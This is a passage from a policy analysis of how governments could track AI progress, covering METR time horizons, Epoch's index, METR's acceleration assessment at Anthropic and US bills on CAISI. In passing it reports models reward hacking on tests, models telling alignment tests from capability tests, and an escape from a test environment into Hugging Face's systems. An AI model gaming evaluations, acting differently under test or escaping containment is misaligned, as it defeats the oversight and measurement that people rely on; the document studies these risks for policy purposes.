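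Estimates of how long tasks take humans are uncertain too. Barry found that 80% of METR's estimated task lengths were within a factor of four of the true length. Some tasks end up among the longest only because someone overestimated their length, so the horizons of the strongest models are probably too long. His rough correction is 30%, but he couldn't rule out anything from zero to 60%.

METR also has to decide how to score attempts in which a model "reward hacks", meaning that it gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR searches for such attempts with language models and keywords, and several people review the flagged attempts before METR settles the scores. A horizon therefore depends partly on human judgement about what counts as a legitimate solution. A public body that published horizons would have to publish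 its rules for this, and ideally the results under more than one rule.

### How quickly the tests saturated

METR released its larger set of tasks on January 29, 2026. METR (2026) already described the new set as nearly saturated in its progress report for February. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on May 8, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The update took months of work, but the best model reached the limit of what the tasks could measure just over three months after their release.

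METR then stopped updating the chart for half a year. In September, its page still showed the May update and listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a time horizon. METR says not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and chooses which ones to test. That is reasonable for a nonprofit, but a government would want a series that doesn't skip important models.

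*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new METR evidence on public models, focusing on abilities that could speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, says the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

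These weak results suggest that a long horizon on coding tasks doesn't carry over to work that requires judgement. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as it often can in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Automatic tests are biased towards the same kinds of tasks as reinforcement learning, since they also need answers that a computer can check.

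Longer tasks are also expensive. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. Four attempts at a task that takes a working month would use 668 hours, more than a quarter of all the human time in the original study. Many attempts would also fail, since only about half of the human attempts at the longer tasks in that study succeeded. This strengthens the case for public funding, because the tasks get more expensive as the results become more important.

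### Whether equal jumps mean equal progress

On METR's chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold increases. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, UC Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test whether the two jumps are equally hard.

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data. They found that difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes but increased fairly steadily elsewhere. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes therefore added much less difficulty than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On tasks left out of the fitting data, their version also predicted results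 better than their baseline, a variant of METR's method.

They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily for tasks longer than METR's current ones. If difficulty levels off again somewhere above 30 hours, horizons could rise sharply without a comparable gain in ability, and a government watching only the horizon might overreact. If difficulty starts rising faster, horizons could stall while models keep improving.

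In some other fields, the time a task takes people may be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier METR work on questions about videos, where human time had little relation to whether AI succeeded, and a 2026 study that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. So an employment ministry should not assume that the time-horizon method applies to office work.

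### How the Epoch index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which doesn't use human time, relies on item-response theory, a method exam designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. If only the strongest students answer a question correctly, the question must be hard, and a student who gets many hard questions right must be strong. Epoch uses the same method to estimate how capable AI models are and how difficult benchmarks are.

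A capability index can compare models even when they share very few useful benchmarks. This may be the case for a model from 2023 and one from 2026, because the old tests are too easy for the newer model and the new tests are too hard for the older one. Models released in between can link the two sets of tests, much as two runners who never raced each other can be compared through opponents they both faced. The index can therefore continue after a saturated benchmark drops out of use, as long as enough models have taken both the old tests and the new ones.

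A disadvantage of a capability index is that its points have no meaning in ordinary terms. The zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, so twice the score does not mean twice the capability. Ministers can use the index to see whether one model is ahead of another, or whether scores are rising faster than before, but not to judge whether a model can do a day's work.

The forum post on METR's horizons found that progress on Epoch's index became roughly twice as fast in early 2024. METR's trend sped up around the same time. This makes it less likely that the acceleration came only from METR's focus on software, although both measures depend on tests with checkable answers. More recently, METR used Anthropic's own version of the index and found that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using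 AI to speed up its own development?*.

Nguyen and Fithian's work suggests that the horizon and the index are more alike than they look. Besides estimating horizons, they used METR's data to estimate each AI system's general ability without converting it into human time. When they rescaled these abilities and plotted them, the chart was almost identical to METR's. METR's trend may therefore be a decent measure of general ability on software tasks even where the hours are misleading.

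### The UK's cyber series

AISI shows that a government can run an indicator like this itself. By the end of 2025, it had found that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, which means growth of about 2.8 times a year.

AISI's 2025 figure implies slower growth than METR's recent trends, but the two are not directly comparable. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between fields, although it found broadly similar exponential growth in those it examined. The period also matters, because METR's own doubling time had become much shorter for recent models. Officials should therefore not plan around AISI's figure without checking for newer data.

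A cyber series is narrower than METR's, but that may be an advantage, because officials responsible for protecting hospitals or power stations can do more with evidence about attacks on computer networks than with a general measure of software ability. AISI also has early access to some models, so it may see a jump in capability before the public does.

AISI has also contributed to METR's series through Inspect, a free testing tool it developed. METR switched from its own software to Inspect for Time Horizon 1.1, and the two tools gave very similar horizons when METR ran the same models on the same new tasks. Shared software makes it easier for organisations to check each other's numbers, and it costs a government far less than a complete testing programme.

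### From test results to real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They have complete instructions, require no knowledge of a project's history, and produce results that a program can check. In one experiment with METR's software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the code's maintainers did. Time horizons are closer to the contractors' times. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer two hours might take an experienced colleague only 7 to 24 minutes.

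Passing a test doesn't guarantee that the work is usable either. METR's *Notes* describe a study of code that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The code had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the gap between charted time horizons and the length of real tasks AI can complete is now so large that the charts mislead people. It compares data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with forecasts and with horizons that others extrapolated from scores on Epoch's index. The real tasks that AI could complete were far shorter than the forecasts and extrapolations implied. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

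This is a strong objection to plans that treat extrapolated horizons as a description of real work, but weaker evidence that AI progress itself has slowed. Employees may give an AI system harder work as it improves, which would hold down its success rate even while its abilities grew. The companies also choose what to publish, and Naam says Anthropic had not released data of the same quality. But a fixed set of tests can't settle the question either, so governments need data from real use as well.

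In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had looked for a similar gap. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. This suggests that AI performance on real work could follow the same trend with a delay, at least for tasks like METR's. Naam's data suggest the delay is getting longer.

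### The measurement trap

Publishing an indicator can also make it less accurate. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, summer 2026) applies an idea from the economist Charles Goodhart to AI. Goodhart observed in 1975 that people who know how they are judged start working towards the measure instead of what it stands for. Schools teach to the test, for example, and Volkswagen designed cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them.

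Gasser and colleagues think the problem is worse for AI. Developers compete on benchmark scores, and test questions leak into training data, as OpenAI disclosed for GPT-4. A model can also learn to behave differently in a test without anyone telling it to. METR reported in November 2026 that recent models were increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests, which check whether they behave as their developers intend, from capability tests, often because something about the setting looked fake.

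Running a finished model on a private task doesn't retrain it, so the claim that models adapt while someone is evaluating them goes too far for tests like METR's. For a score to improve through adaptation, a developer has to train a new version on the task or a similar one. This leaves evaluators some room to protect a test.

The most obvious protection is to keep the tasks secret. About 85% of METR's tasks are private. Barry recalculated the horizons without the public tasks, and most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon dropped by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Most of that drop came from a few public machine learning tasks, including one that Opus 4.5 had always failed and Opus 4.6 always passed.

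The difference looks suspicious, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the ones behind the difference. The model also seemed especially good at that kind of task. METR noticed the difference by using private tasks, but these didn't reveal its cause. Keeping tasks private also can't stop a developer from training on similar tasks of its own, which might give a model real skill or only make it better at that kind of test.

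Evaluators can also replace old tasks with new ones. This helps with leaks and saturation, but it can make results harder to compare over time, as the changed doubling times in Time Horizon 1.1 show. To link the old and new versions, METR retested earlier models on the new tasks, but it could do this for only 14 of 33, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. A government that wanted a reliable long series could ask developers to keep retired models available for testing.

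Another reply is to use several indicators, so that a developer can't improve its standing by concentrating on one. *Benchmarks Matter*, the ARC Prize Foundation's advice for the US AI Action Plan, proposed something similar. A federal benchmarking hub would maintain a portfolio of tests, focus on areas such as security and economic competitiveness, and report regularly to policymakers. The foundation has a stake in the idea, since it makes AI benchmarks and also proposed that the government work with outside benchmark organisations.

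Gasser and colleagues support using several measures but warn against combining them into one score. A model can become more capable while getting less safe or less fair, and a single number would hide that. The criticism applies only partly to Epoch's index, because Epoch presents it as a measure of capability, not safety. But a government that used the index alone could miss a model's sudden gain in one dangerous skill, such as hacking, if its other abilities had improved only slightly.

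They think secret tests and frequent updates are necessary but not enough. They want oversight bodies to check regularly whether a measure still reflects what it was meant to, and to treat its decline as evidence about the industry. They also want every major evaluation framework to have a "sunset clause", so that it expires unless someone shows it still works.

So far, the pressure on time horizons has come mostly from publicity and competition. If a government attached a costly rule to a 40-hour horizon, developers would have a reason to keep their models just below that threshold, or to dispute how METR scored a few long tasks. The expiry date would also have to come soon, because an annual review of Time Horizon 1.1 would have been due in January 2027, more than eight months after METR warned that it could no longer measure the best models reliably.

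## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research: METR at Anthropic

Time horizons and capability indexes track how good AI systems are, but not why they are improving. Governments also need to know whether AI is speeding up the research that produces its successors, because forecasts that extend a past trend assume that progress will continue at the same pace.

Suppose a ministry is drafting a law that will take three years to come into force, and the ministry expects AI progress to continue at the pace of 2024 and 2025. If the pace has since doubled and stays there, those three years will bring as much progress as six years at the earlier pace. The ratio of the current pace to the earlier one is the acceleration factor. A steady factor of two is easy to allow for once measured, but the factor may keep growing as AI systems take over more of the research.

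In their September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues explain how this could happen. AI systems add to the labour available for research, which produces better systems, which add still more labour, but improvements also get harder to find. The paper uses a number called r, the "returns to research effort", to describe the balance between these two effects once AI does all the research. If r is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the added labour and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates.

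Estimates of r for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half after full automation, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

But there may well be other obstacles. Training runs can take three months or more, some research tasks may be hard to automate, and experiments require computing power. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, the limited data available suggest that an explosion driven by software alone is not possible. Chan and colleagues think AI's productivity gains are still below the level that would trigger one, though probably getting close.

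### What companies could count

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest thing to count. Anthropic says its AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. This shows how widely the company uses AI, but not how much AI speeds up its research. Writing code may not have been what limited the speed of research, and a company can approve much more code without getting a better model.

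A second measure is the share of research that AI leads. Anthropic's version, the R&D Automation Index, is the source of the rise from 1% to 26% that Chan and colleagues cite. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, so a model that overrates AI work would inflate the index.

Even an accurate figure for the share of work AI leads is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). AI could also help people do their own work much faster without leading any of it, and that share would not change.

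Benjamin Todd, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), extrapolated from Anthropic's data. ("RSI" means recursive self-improvement.) He concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks are about as easy to hand over as the first quarter of tasks, which seems doubtful because companies have good reason to automate the easy tasks first.

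Companies can also ask employees how much more productive AI makes them. A survey is quick and can cover work that no benchmark measures, such as planning an experiment, but people are poor judges of their own speed.

Algorithmic efficiency, or how much less computing power it takes to reach the same level of capability, is closer to what planners want to know because it measures improvements in the methods themselves. However, calculating it properly requires training details that companies guard closely, and it doesn't show whether a person or an AI system found the improvement.

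Similarly, growth on a capability index shows how quickly models are improving on the index's tests, but not why. The improvement could come from more computing power, better data, new staff or AI assistance.

Outsiders can try to work without company data. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cyber security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. Anyone can repeat such an analysis, but it misses discoveries that companies keep to themselves.

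So a government would need at least two kinds of measure. An index or an efficiency measure can show whether progress has sped up, and data on computing power, staff and AI use can help explain why.

### The proposal for compulsory reporting

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report standardised indicators to regulators and outside auditors. Jack Clark, a co-author, also wrote a 2021 proposal with Whittlestone that would have given governments only the access that customers have.

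Companies would report information that helps to estimate how likely an intelligence explosion is, including how they divide research spending between people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI systems that do research. Nobody can estimate r well without that breakdown. Companies would also report how much of their research AI does and how fast their algorithms improve, so that officials could notice an explosion starting.

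The rest concerns human control. Regulators would learn how a company decides to give an AI system a larger role in its research, how staff supervise the system, and what incidents have occurred. The risks of an acceleration factor of two would be very different with careful supervision than with almost none.

The paper also suggests that governments go beyond written reports. They could require independent evaluators to test AI systems before a company uses them internally, or place auditors inside companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with resident inspectors at power plants. They could also pay for outside groups to build measurement capacity. The strictest rules would probably apply only to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or above some threshold, which the paper doesn't specify.

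The existing rules that Chan and colleagues find inadequate include California's and New York's frontier AI laws and the EU's code of practice.

### What METR could see

METR's work at Anthropic shows what an outside evaluator can learn when a company cooperates. It ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

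Anthropic gave METR data on the main stages of training and the computing power used in each. These stages include pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and, later, reinforcement learning. Anthropic also shared test scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. METR interviewed about 15 employees.

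The Indian Express reported that three of the unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. They mattered to the result because an outsider looking only at released models would have been several months behind.

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models. So METR relied heavily on data that Anthropic had collected and chosen to share. It still had far more access than a customer gets, and called that access "unprecedented".

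### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

METR found that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means the company made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace.

The estimate changes with the choice of models and method:

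| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

METR got a higher figure than the one published with Haiku 5.5 because it added data from newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This is good evidence for the argument that governments need to see internal models.

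The 1.4 figure for all developers is harder to interpret. METR offers two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so comparing it with them would be misleading. These explanations have quite different implications for planning, and the public figures aren't enough to tell which is right.

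METR's overall judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look more impressive. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and an average over the whole year could miss that. The index had also sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's assessment.

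Most of the METR staff on the project reached the twofold estimate, but the team still disagreed. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

### How much of this AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was still adding compute, which made its models better, but this growth had not sped up enough to explain why the models were improving faster.

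METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR stresses that the 80% is very uncertain, and other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, so it shouldn't be applied to the whole year.

The number would be hard to measure precisely even with perfect access, because nobody can rerun the year at Anthropic without AI assistance. Researchers may also have found better methods on their own while using AI for other things, and those methods would raise the index just as AI assistance would.

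Most of the help came from AI systems working as assistants to human researchers. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). However, METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

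This seems inconsistent with the R&D Automation Index, which had already reached 26% in August. The likely explanation is that AI was completing many ordinary pieces of research by itself, while people still made the contributions that most improved the main stages of training. A government that tracked only the share of work done by AI would miss this difference.

METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data and computing power, and found no evidence of a significant one that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it has little confidence in this conclusion. Eleven weeks of access to one company was evidently not enough to settle whether the pace will keep increasing, which is the most important question for forecasts.

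### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would have been without AI. This was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

The obvious explanation is that the employees overestimated. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers. But the employees could be right about their own work without the company being 12 times as fast, because not all of the work speeds up equally. If AI makes a share p of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is:

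1 / ((1 − p) + p/12)

Computer scientists know this relationship as Amdahl's law. Here p is the share of the total time that the affected work took before AI:

| Share of work that goes 12 times as fast | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 55% | 2.0 times |
| 75% | 3.2 times |
| 90% | 5.7 times |

So AI could make more than half of the work 12 times as fast and still only double the overall pace. The work that stays slow might be waiting for a training run to finish or deciding which experiment should get scarce computing power.

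The table also suggests why a twofold speed-up might grow. If AI's share of the work rose from 55% to 90%, the already doubled pace would nearly triple, even if AI got no faster at the work it already did. But if the remaining tasks prove hard to automate, the speed-up could stay near twofold no matter how fast AI becomes at the others.

Extra labour may also bring diminishing returns, because researchers can duplicate each other's work and good ideas get harder to find. If a twelvefold increase in labour only doubled the pace of progress, each doubling of labour would increase the pace by about 21%. Both effects probably apply at Anthropic, and together with some overestimation by employees they could easily account for the gap between 12 and 2. These calculations are only illustrations because the polls didn't measure which tasks had sped up.

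METR has its own reason to distrust such polls. In an experiment it ran in 2025, programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down by 19%.

By February 2026, METR was reporting new data on how AI accelerates software developers, so the 19% figure is out of date as an estimate of what current systems do. The lesson about self-reports will hold for longer, because it concerns how people judge their own speed. A company can reduce the problem by timing similar tasks with and without AI, although this gets harder when staff no longer want to work without it.

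### What Anthropic had said in its risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models. Its February 2026 report argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with this conclusion but thought the report's evidence did not adequately support it.

Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of Anthropic's staff. The sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and their framing could have affected the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR objected to the wider argument too, because it left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before automating all of it.

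METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It recommended running a larger survey with more detailed answer options and using other indicators that might give earlier warning.

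The February report also relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic did not publish, including internal tests of AI research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's public position in August was that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

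METR later read a private version of the August report, which was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

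Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was about it. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for automated research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but it thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the November assessment, writing that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic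 acceleration".

A threshold near two is hard to use when the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A company can wait a long time on ambiguous evidence if it only has to act once it is confident that the factor exceeds two, but it may act too early if it has to act as soon as two is plausible. Anthropic could at least publish its central estimate and range, so that readers could see how close the decision was.

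### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, and it could disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected its findings. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

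METR acknowledges that readers cannot examine much of the evidence or compare it with evidence from elsewhere, so they have to rely on METR's judgement far more than it thinks is ideal. This is a serious limitation because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together, so other experts might have reached a different conclusion.

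Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the published index does. That may be right, but nobody outside the two organisations can check it. He notes that the redactions also covered the analysis of bottlenecks, the part a forecaster would most want to see.

McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He gives two reasons for them. The information is commercially sensitive, and publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He thinks Anthropic made the right choice but says it is still weighing the costs and benefits.

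The roadmap argument is a good reason to withhold some of the evidence. If a particular training method had caused much of the acceleration, publishing it would help competitors whose safety practices might be worse. But Anthropic also decided which information was too sensitive, and it had commercial interests. It was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month, in what could be the largest offering ever. Investors might welcome evidence of rapid progress, and regulators might respond to it with new rules, so it isn't obvious whether those interests favored publishing the evidence or withholding it.

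Neither of McCandlish's reasons justifies withholding the evidence from a government that would keep it confidential. Officials could read the full assessment, or have their own experts repeat parts of the analysis, without giving competitors a roadmap. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A standing duty to report in confidence would be less dramatic and would give officials the same information routinely instead of only after a controversy. But the government would need to keep the information secure and have staff who could understand it.

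On November 5, McCandlish said that Anthropic planned to publish in the coming weeks its own analysis of the speed of its progress. It would cover where the company stands relative to its safety policy and describe new security measures. A useful version would include the estimates that the August report left out, with their ranges.

### Comparing Anthropic with other companies

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so it can't show whether the whole industry has sped up. Other companies have disclosed less comparable information. OpenAI told METR for an earlier report that "practically all parts of the company" use AI assistance, and Google said that its staff use AI in almost all work that involves writing code. These statements describe how common AI use is, but neither gives an acceleration factor.

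OpenAI also publishes some indicators of its research automation, but Chan and colleagues call voluntary reporting across the industry incomplete and uneven. Two companies could each report that AI does 30% of their research but define "research" or "does" differently.

As a rough check, the index that includes all developers' models gives a factor of 1.4, which suggests that progress elsewhere may have sped up less. But Anthropic's result rose from 1.7 to 1.9 when METR included newer unreleased models, and other companies' unreleased models could change the industry figure too. To find out, someone would need similar access to several companies over the same period and the authority to use the same definitions at each.

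## US bills to make a federal centre track AI progress

An outsider comparing several AI companies would need access to all of them and the authority to require them to use the same measures. In the United States, the obvious candidate is CAISI, a small Commerce Department centre that tests AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In 2026, members of Congress wrote several bills that would give the centre a legal basis and have it track AI progress.

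The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is the bill that deals most directly with AI research automation. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced it in the House on August 27, 2026. OurCongress' *H.R. 10180* (2026) lists it as awaiting action in the House Science Committee.

### What the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would direct the head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, to assess trends in what AI systems can do, including how well they can research and develop other AI systems on their own. The bill doesn't name CAISI, but Rep. George Whitesides' office says in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that CAISI would do the monitoring.

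NIST would use whatever the companies disclose and "other information", which could presumably include benchmark scores or an assessment like METR's. The bill sets no schedule and names no indicators, so a single report in 2027 would arguably be enough to comply, and a later one could use different measures, making any trend hard to see.

In June, the House Science Committee had already added a similar duty to another bill when it accepted a Whitesides amendment by voice vote. The August bill adds a way for evaluators to get figures from inside the companies.

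CAISI tests models before release under memorandums of understanding, which are written agreements with the developers. The bill would bar NIST from signing one unless the developer agrees to disclose, when asked, how far AI did the research or development behind the model under test. It gives three examples of what evaluators might request:

- a metric that the company already keeps in the ordinary course of business
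- an estimate of how much of the work AI did without human review
- a description of how the company made that estimate

Under such an agreement, evaluators could ask Anthropic for its published R&D Automation Index and any other figures it tracks, most of which aren't public. The estimate of work done without human review could be the most useful item, because a company where AI writes 80% of the code and people check all of it has much more control than one where nobody checks. However, the bill doesn't define "human review", so an engineer who skims a summary of a thousand changes might count as a reviewer at one company but not at another.

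The disclosure duty covers only the model under test, so evaluators would get new figures only when a company submitted a new model, and only on how that model was built. If the company kept a stronger model for its own use, evaluators might not hear about it until it had helped build a model the company wanted to sell. This delay could matter a good deal, because METR's estimate for Anthropic rose when METR included unreleased models.

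The bill also requires every evaluation under these agreements to test whether the model can do AI research autonomously. It lets NIST choose the test, which seems sensible given how quickly tests saturate. A test doesn't depend on the company's own figures, but evaluators would want both, because the test measures what a model can do and the figures describe what the company has it do. If a model did very well on research tasks but its developer reported almost no AI involvement in research, evaluators would know to ask why.

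### What "voluntary" means here

The bill imposes conditions on NIST, and developers that have not signed an agreement do not have to disclose anything. Harrigan's office stresses in *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (2026) that the bill creates no new regulatory mandates and keeps participation voluntary.

This design could backfire. At present, a company that wants to keep its research figures private can still let CAISI test its models. Under the bill, NIST would have to turn that company away, and the government would lose the test as well as the figures. (The restriction is on entering into agreements, so existing ones would probably continue on their old terms.)

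Companies have reasons to stay. Refusing would look bad so soon after they promised to accept more outside scrutiny, and FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that a White House executive order in June asked for early access to models. But a company is most likely to refuse when its figures are alarming or commercially valuable, which is when the government would most want to see them.

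Whitesides's office presents the bill as a response to the "Pacing the Frontier" statement that AI company employees signed in July, and to an escape from a test environment the same month. According to MeriTalk, this was the escape in which OpenAI models got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. The incident shows how little the government can see, but an estimate of AI's share in research would not have warned of it. Under the compulsory incident reporting proposed in a different bill, officials would at least have learned of it soon afterwards.

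### The Great American AI Act draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a much larger plan on June 4. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a 269-page discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. It would establish CAISI in law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029.

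The draft gives the centre's director 27 duties. One is to "monitor and assess overall trends" in AI progress in the United States and among its competitors, including progress towards "key milestones in advanced artificial intelligence", which the draft doesn't define. Another duty is to catalogue the metrics that companies and academics already use and test how well they work. This could help officials, who have no neutral guide to the weaknesses of time horizons, capability indexes or companies' own figures.

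Each year the centre would report to one committee in each chamber of Congress. The report would cover trends in computing infrastructure, energy and chips, compare American and foreign capabilities, and assess security-relevant capabilities that AI systems have now or are "plausibly expected to possess in the upcoming years".

This last item calls for a forecast, but its wording is too vague to score. "Plausibly" could mean 10% or 70%, and "upcoming years" could mean two or ten. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that requires a probability and a date for each capability. The draft's workforce title already includes sections headed "Detailed employment forecasts for AI-sensitive occupations" and "Forecasting prize competition".

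The draft strictly protects information that companies share with the centre for these duties. The information would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the centre could publish it only with the company's consent. No federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the activity it describes. On a plain reading, if a developer told the centre that AI now did 90% of its research with little supervision, no agency could rely on that figure to impose rules on the research.

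The restriction would probably make companies more willing to share information, but it also removes the link between measurement and decisions that Whittlestone and Clark thought a monitoring body most needed. It is unclear how the restriction fits with another part of the draft, in which the centre refers problems that auditors find to the Attorney General.

The section that creates the centre would expire three years after it became law. Gasser and colleagues want expiry dates for evaluation frameworks, but an expiry date for the whole institution is riskier, because an indicator becomes more valuable the longer it runs. The director would have up to five months to take office, and hiring would take longer, so the centre might have only about two years of consistent data when Congress decided whether to keep it.

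### What developers would have to disclose

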